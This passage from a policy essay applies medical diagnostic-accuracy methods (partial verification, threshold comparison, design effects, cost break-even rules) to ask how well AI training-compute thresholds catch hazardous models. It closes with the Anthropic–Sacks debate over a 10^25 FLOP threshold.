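The top row is the Begg–Greenes estimate. In the example, the staff actually picked 12 of the 20 hazardous models but only 78 of the 880 harmless ones, so a hazardous model was about 7 times as likely to be picked. A real regulator would not know this ratio. Kosinski and Barnhart call assumptions of this kind "ultimately uncheckable", so an honest report would include the whole table and an explanation of which rows seem plausible.

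Even a modest random sample improves the estimate more than a better argument about the ratio does. Suppose the regulator also checks a random 90 of the 810 models that its staff passed over, and none is hazardous. At 95% confidence, at most about 25 misses remain undiscovered. Counting the 12 misses that the staff found, the sensitivity therefore lies between 30 of 67 and 30 of 42, or 45% and 71%.

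### Comparing two thresholds

Legislators often have to choose between two thresholds, and this takes much less evidence than measuring either one's sensitivity. Suppose the threshold in the example is 10^25 FLOP, and that 12 of the 100 flagged models also exceed 10^26, including 9 of the 30 hazardous ones. If the whole population contains *D* hazardous models, then:

relative sensitivity = (9 / *D*) / (30 / *D*) = 9 / 30 = 0.3

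The unknown *D* cancels, so the higher threshold catches 30% as many hazardous models as the lower one, however many lie below 10^25. The same cancellation works for harmless models. The higher threshold flags 3 and the lower one flags 70, so the higher threshold's false-alarm rate is about 4% of the lower one's.

| Hazardous models below 10^25 | Sensitivity at 10^25 | Sensitivity at 10^26 | Ratio | Difference |
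|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 0.3 | 70 points |
| 20 | 60% | 18% | 0.3 | 42 points |
| 270 | 10% | 3% | 0.3 | 7 points |

The regulator therefore knows the ratio between the two sensitivities but not the difference. It also knows that lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would flag 21 more hazardous models and add 67 false alarms, or about three for each hazardous model. A legislature could use these figures to choose between the two thresholds, but it could not tell whether either is good enough, or whether 10^24 would be better, because nobody has checked the models below 10^25.

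Medical researchers use this design to compare a new screening test with an old one when they cannot justify biopsies for people who test negative on both. According to *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997), it does not give unbiased estimates of either test's own true-positive and false-positive rates. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* compared three tests this way but also reported each test's own sensitivity, on the grounds that disease was almost impossible in women who tested negative on all three. A similar assumption about AI models below a compute threshold would be bold, because they include most biological tools.

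Two compute thresholds are easier to compare with each other than most pairs of medical tests are. Every model above 10^26 FLOP is also above 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator comparing those thresholds only needs to evaluate the models above the lower one. To compare compute with a different screen, such as a cheap benchmark, the regulator would have to evaluate every model that either screen flags.

The EU is well placed to do this for the two thresholds now in law, because the AI Act already requires evaluations of models offered in Europe that exceed the lower threshold. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the evaluations would have to use the same definition of a hazardous model.

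### How many models there are

Every method except comparing two thresholds requires a count of unflagged models, and random sampling also requires a list of them. No complete register of AI models appears to exist, and Pavlou and colleagues note that medical researchers rarely have a complete register of patients either.

Epoch AI maintains what it calls the largest public database of AI models, with over 3,700 entries, but it is not exhaustive. It marks models as notable if they are, for example, highly cited, widely used or state of the art. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, but only 156 were notable. A separate search found 33 public models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast how many models would exceed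 each threshold through 2028.

| Training compute | Models known by mid-2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | At least 2 | 24 (90% interval 12 to 38) |
| 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | About 31 | About 53 |
| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | At least 290 or so | No forecast |
| Below 10^23 FLOP | Unknown | No forecast |

The forecasts date from April 2025. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as McCandlish said, the forecast for the top row may be too high. Claude Opus 4 was one of the two models that Epoch AI placed in that row in 2025, but Epoch AI labelled its estimate for the model speculative.

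The counts also leave out models that their developers have never revealed, like the internal research model in the Hugging Face incident. The counts treat a model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share an entry. A regulator would have to decide whether to sample the two separately, and how much evaluating the second would add.

Given these numbers, the sample sizes in the 1,000-model example look too small. Suppose 24 models exceed 10^26 and 6 of them are hazardous. To show that the threshold catches at least half of all hazardous models, the regulator must rule out 7 or more misses, which means checking about 35% of the unflagged models and finding none hazardous. That is about 105 evaluations if there are 300 unflagged models, but more than 1,000 if there are 3,000. The percentage depends on how many misses the regulator has to rule out, so the number of evaluations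 grows in proportion to the number of unflagged models.

A legal boundary would at least make the population of models finite. A register could use the Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model, 10^23 FLOP, as its lower limit, although many biological tools would fall outside that criterion and need a separate list.

Without a register, medical researchers often use consecutive sampling, which takes every eligible patient who arrives during a set period. Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of 31 meta-analyses in which studies without consecutive sampling overestimated accuracy by 50% compared with those that used it. In one consecutive study, emergency clinicians' ultrasound scans found 70% of blood clots in the leg, while studies that had selected their patients less strictly reported 100%. An AI institute could likewise evaluate every model above 10^23 FLOP that developers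 release in a given month. This would prevent the institute from choosing only famous models, though it would still miss unreleased ones.

### Undisclosed compute and costly evaluations

Even when a model is on the list, an analyst may not know whether its training compute is above the threshold. Epoch AI counted 70 notable models from 2023, but only 44 had a known or estimated training compute.

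Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. A model with a speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP could therefore have been trained with anywhere from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese language model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the true 7.9 × 10^24, which would wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

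Estimates like these are reasonable for counting large models, but they should not be used to study a threshold's accuracy, because the method assigns more compute to models that score better. Compute would then appear to identify the most capable models partly because capability had determined the compute figures. A regulator with legal powers can ask developers for the actual compute figures, though Heim and Koessler point out that there is no standard way to measure them.

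Cost is probably the hardest limit to overcome. No existing institute could realistically carry out 474 studies as thorough as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss.

A benchmark that is easy to run could reduce the number of full evaluations. The regulator would run it on all 900 unflagged models, then fully evaluate many of the high scorers and a random few of the low scorers, weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Only the full evaluation would decide whether a model counts as hazardous, so the benchmark would not serve as a weaker reference test. A poor benchmark would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

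### What a report on a threshold's accuracy should contain

Medical researchers have two standard checklists for studies of this kind. QUADAS helps readers judge whether a study's design could have biased its results. The original version has 14 items, and its successor, QUADAS-2, groups the sources of bias under four headings: patient selection, the test under study, the reference standard, and flow and timing. STARD lists what authors should report. It began with 25 items and now has 30.

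Checklists do not guarantee good studies. Fontela, Pant Pai and colleagues (2009), in *Quality and Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in TB, HIV and Malaria*, applied both checklists to 90 studies published from 2004 to 2006, soon after the checklists appeared. Every study had at least one design flaw. Only 62% tested a suitable range of patients, 11% reported how severe the patients' disease was or what other conditions they had, and 10% gave separate accuracy figures for subgroups. Partial verification was less common, affecting at most 8% of studies.

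Adapted to a compute threshold, the main items would require a report to state:

- the population, including its lowest level of compute, the period it covers and whether it includes unreleased models and later versions
- how the researchers chose models for evaluation, and each model's chance of selection
- the number of models in each class and compute band, and how many of them the researchers evaluated
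- the threshold, which the researchers should fix in advance, since picking the best-performing cut-off afterwards exaggerates its accuracy
- how they counted training compute, and which figures came from developers and which from outside estimates
- the target condition and the reference evaluation, with enough detail about prompts, tools and further training for someone else to repeat it
- whether the evaluators knew a model's training compute when they judged it
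- whether every model had the same evaluation, and whether the compute figure and the evaluation refer to the same version
- how many models had unclear results or unknown compute, with a cautious calculation that counts hazardous models of unknown compute as misses and harmless ones as false alarms
- how many developers refused or withdrew, and their reasons if known
- the full two-by-two table, before and after weighting, for each class as well as overall
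- confidence intervals, and bounds for any models that the researchers did not select at random

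## Where AI models differ from patients

These methods come from medicine, where each patient is a separate case and cannot choose the test result. AI developers, however, decide how much compute to use and often release many versions of the same model. Some defenders of compute thresholds would add that a rule used only to start an inquiry does not need to be as accurate as a medical test.

### Developers can respond to a threshold

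A developer can plan a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid a law that applies from 10^26, whereas a man cannot choose a PSA level of 3.9 because his doctor recommends biopsies above 4. Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage that developers can estimate training compute in advance, but this also lets developers plan around the threshold.

The simplest way to do this is to train a slightly smaller model. Going by the relation Mertens and colleagues found between compute and MMLU-Pro scores, cutting a run from 1.5 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP would lower an expected score of 50% to about 46%. A developer might think that drop worthwhile to avoid a set of legal duties. Cutting a run from 10^27 to just under 10^26 FLOP would lower the same score to about 31%, which few frontier companies would accept.

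A developer can also derive a small model from a large one. Besides distillation, the Center for Data Innovation lists quantization (storing parameters less precisely), pruning (removing some of them) and sparse upcycling (reusing a finished model's parameters in a new design). These models can retain much of the larger model's behaviour at a fraction of its cost. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

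How such responses change a threshold's accuracy depends on who responds. In the 1,000-model example, the threshold flags 30 of the 50 hazardous models and 70 harmless ones:

| Response to the threshold | Hazardous models in existence | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60% | 30% |
| 10 flagged hazardous models shrink below it and stay hazardous | 50 | 40% | 22% |
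| 10 flagged hazardous models shrink below it and become harmless | 40 | 50% | 22% |
| 35 flagged harmless models shrink below it | 50 | 60% | 46% |

In the third row the public is safer, even though sensitivity has fallen. Accuracy figures from before the law cannot show which of these responses will follow. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The law also creates a form of spectrum bias, because the regulator calibrates the threshold on models built without regard to it and then applies it to models built with it in mind.

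Heim and Koessler reply that less compute generally means a weaker model, and they regard efficiency gains as gradual progress in technique, not active evasion. The motive doesn't affect the screen's accuracy, because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses a hazardous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP whatever the reason for its size. But their argument is a good reason to expect few large cuts in compute, so most avoidance should come from developers who would otherwise have been just above the threshold.

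Economists look for this kind of avoidance by checking for bunching, an excess of cases just below a legal cut-off and a shortage just above it. Bunching here would mean unusually many models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and unusually few between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26. Public compute estimates are too imprecise to test for this convincingly. Even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates can be off by a factor of 3, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could appear anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26. McCandlish's statement about the Claude models doesn't establish bunching either, because it gave no totals for individual models.

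A regulator could run the test on developers' own figures, but it would have to watch for developers near the threshold who choose whichever accounting method gives the lower total. A cluster would be stronger evidence if it appeared only after the law passed. Whatever the result, the regulator should repeat its random sample of unflagged models after a threshold takes effect and after each change to it.

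### Models come in families

A developer may release a base model, versions tuned for conversation or programming, and successors that continue training an old model. If the weights are public, anyone can make more versions. Versions of one base model share most of their training, so if one lacks a dangerous capability, the others probably lack it too. For example, the versions of DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 that CAISI tested share a base model, so they are closer to one case than to several.

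Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

effective sample size = number of models evaluated / design effect

Here *m* is the number of models evaluated in each family, and *ρ* is the correlation between the verdicts on two models from the same family. *ρ* is 0 if those verdicts are no more alike than verdicts on unrelated models, and 1 if they are always the same. Suppose a regulator picks nine families at random and evaluates all ten models in each. With *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 90 evaluations carry about as much information as 16 evaluations of unrelated models.

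| Correlation within families | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 9 |

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and the true correlation probably depends on the target condition. Fine-tuning on biology could give one version a capability that the rest of its family lacks, while most versions in a family are likely to share general programming skill.

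Finding no hazardous models in a sample can be much weaker evidence that the screen missed few when models come in families. Suppose the 900 unflagged models in the example form 90 families of ten, and each family is either entirely hazardous or entirely harmless. If the regulator evaluates nine whole families and finds no hazardous models, up to 24 of the 90 families could still be hazardous at 95% confidence. The screen could therefore have missed as many as 240 models, and its sensitivity could be as low as 11%. When the regulator drew 90 models individually and found none hazardous, the limits were 28 missed models and a sensitivity of 52%.

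Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test both eyes of the same patient, and the remedy in both cases is to spread the evaluations across patients or model families. If the regulator takes one model from each of the 90 families, *m* is 1 and the design effect disappears. A simple random sample from a complete list also avoids most of the loss, since it seldom includes many members of one family.

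Sensitivity can also differ depending on whether it is calculated over models or families. If the 30 flagged hazardous models came from 30 families and the 20 missed ones from only two others, the threshold would catch 60% of hazardous models but 94% of hazardous families (30 of 32). The family figure is more relevant to a regulator that wants early warning of a new capability, while the model figure is better for one that wants to know how many dangerous models people can download.

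Dependence within families has an advantage as well, because one evaluation provides evidence about several models. If a share *p* of unflagged models is hazardous, then:

chance that a relative of a hazardous model is hazardous = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *ρ*

chance that a relative of a harmless model is hazardous = *p* × (1 − *ρ*)

With *p* = 2% and *ρ* = 0.5, finding that one model in a family is hazardous raises the chance that each other member is hazardous from 2% to 51%, and finding that it is harmless lowers the chance to 1%. A regulator could therefore check one member of each family first, then check the rest of any family where that member is hazardous.

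Anthropic proposes a similar shortcut in its framework. A developer would have to publish a new system card, which summarises a model's tests and results, only if the model was materially more capable than the developer's earlier covered models in one of the four risk categories, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable model. Developers would not have to repeat the paperwork for near-identical versions, but the proposal relies on them to judge correctly which versions those are.

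### The defence of compute as a rough filter

Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold mainly to let regulators see which models might cause large-scale harm and to make companies invest in understanding those risks. It can do both even if most of the models it flags are not hazardous. If the initial requirements are light, a false alarm leads only to a notification and some testing.

The more accurate alternatives also come too late, since nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before its release. In its comments on a draft policy report for California, the legal research organisation LawAI calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommends pairing them with exemptions, tiered requirements and capability evaluations. Heim and Koessler expect rules outside the regulation of general-purpose AI to deal with some small but dangerous models.

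The "rough filter" argument is a good defence against complaints about false alarms, because a closer look at a harmless model can correct the mistake. It works less well for misses, because a hazardous model that isn't flagged gets no closer look. A filter that only starts an inquiry should therefore accept many false alarms to keep misses low, like the PSA cut-off of 1.1 that found 83% of cancers at a specificity of 39%. The argument supports a low threshold with light initial duties better than a high threshold with heavy ones.

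### When an evaluation is worth its cost

How rough a filter can be depends on what its mistakes cost. A simple rule is to evaluate a model when:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the model is hazardous, *L* is the loss an evaluation would avert if it is, and *C* is the cost of the evaluation. The break-even probability is *C*/*L*.

Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million. A hazardous model that nobody evaluates has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and an evaluation, with the safeguards that follow from it, would prevent half of such losses. Then *L* is 10% × 50% × $1 billion = $50 million, and the break-even probability is 4%. With the estimates from the earlier stratified sample, the rule gives these results:

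| Group | Probability of hazard | Expected loss averted per evaluation | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged models | 30% | $15 million | Yes |
| All unflagged models, on average | 2.2% | $1.1 million | No |
| Unflagged general-purpose models within a factor of ten of the threshold | 10% | $5 million | Yes |
| Unflagged biological models | 10% | $5 million | Yes |

Two groups of unflagged models are worth evaluating, although the average for all unflagged models doesn't show this. Evaluating all 200 models in those groups would cost $400 million and avert an expected $1 billion in losses.

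The regulator could not have filled in the last three rows without evaluating unflagged models. If it had checked only flagged ones, the probability of hazard below the threshold could have been anything from 0% to 100%, and the regulator could not have used the rule to decide. Even after a simple random sample of 90 unflagged models, two of which were hazardous, the 95% interval for that probability is 0.3% to 7.4%, which includes the break-even point of 4%. Calling a filter good enough therefore implies a claim about how often the models it does not flag are hazardous, which nobody has measured.

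The evidence is harder to get when the potential loss is larger. At $100 billion, the break-even probability would be 0.04%, or less than one model in 900, and no practical sample could show that the true probability was lower.

Some people would prefer a fixed limit on risk to a comparison of costs. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. Regulators would still need to estimate the risk from unflagged models to know whether it was within such a limit. Koessler and colleagues add that somebody has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits and how to treat uncertainty. The break-even rule requires the same decisions, but it forces people to state their assumptions.

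### The dispute over lowering the American threshold

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for federal rules that start at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the current state thresholds, but cover only very large companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, renewed the call for federal regulation in a letter of 30 November 2026 (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

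Anthropic says it based the scope of its proposal on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs. It expects that amount may fall, and suggests an annual review and perhaps an eventual switch to a capability threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company has cited Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, as evidence that the risks are real. But Mythos is a frontier model, with an outside estimate of about 10^27 FLOP, so its abilities are weak evidence about a model trained with 3 × 10^25. McCandlish's disclosure supports the proposal more directly, because it implies that some very capable models already fall below the current American compute threshold.

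David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects that the rules would impose fixed costs, which well-funded laboratories can absorb more easily than small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that the proposed threshold is about 100 times below the leading models. When an Anthropic draft bill leaked in October, Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

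Fixed costs are a reasonable concern. A $2 million evaluation would add 29% to the $7 million computing bill that Heim and Koessler estimated for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but only 3% to the $70 million bill at 10^26. Anthropic also wants developers to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator, certify compliance every year and run a security programme that covers insider threats, which together would be hard for a start-up to afford.

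Anthropic's size conditions address much of the objection because they exempt small companies however much compute they use, which also removes those companies' incentive to stay below 10^25. Sacks's argument would be much stronger if Congress passed a bill without those conditions. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei has denied seeking an advantage over smaller rivals and said the company tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies".

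The size conditions spare the small developers that Sacks worries about, but they may also exempt the models for which a duty to evaluate would make the most difference. A legal duty prevents only the losses that voluntary testing would not have prevented, and the largest developers already test many of their models. In the earlier example, where large developers evaluated everything they made, 15 of the 20 missed hazardous models came from other companies.

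Sacks supports some regulation. In September he called transparency and audit standards a good idea if the auditors were truly independent, and agreed that large AI companies should face product liability, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg interview. One clear advantage of liability over a compute threshold is that it gives developers a reason to apply the break-even rule to every model, flagged or not, using their private knowledge of what the model can do. But a small company cannot pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so the company's own *L* is limited to what it could lose.

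Independent audits need standards too. The leaked draft lets evaluators certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who warns that evaluators would then compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". That would lower *C* but also *L*.

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast implies about 53 models between the two thresholds by the end of 2026. At $2 million each, evaluating them all would cost $106 million. If finding a hazardous model averted a $50 million loss, at least 3 of the 53 would have to be hazardous for the evaluations to pay for themselves. If delays and lost competition raised the full cost to $10 million per model, at least 11 would have to be hazardous.

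Anthropic would need to show how many models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are hazardous, which European evaluations could help establish, and how much harm mandatory evaluation would prevent beyond what companies already do. Sacks would need to show how many small developers a particular bill would cover, what compliance would cost each of them, and how many would give up or train smaller models as a result. Neither side needs to count the hazardous models below 10^25 FLOP.
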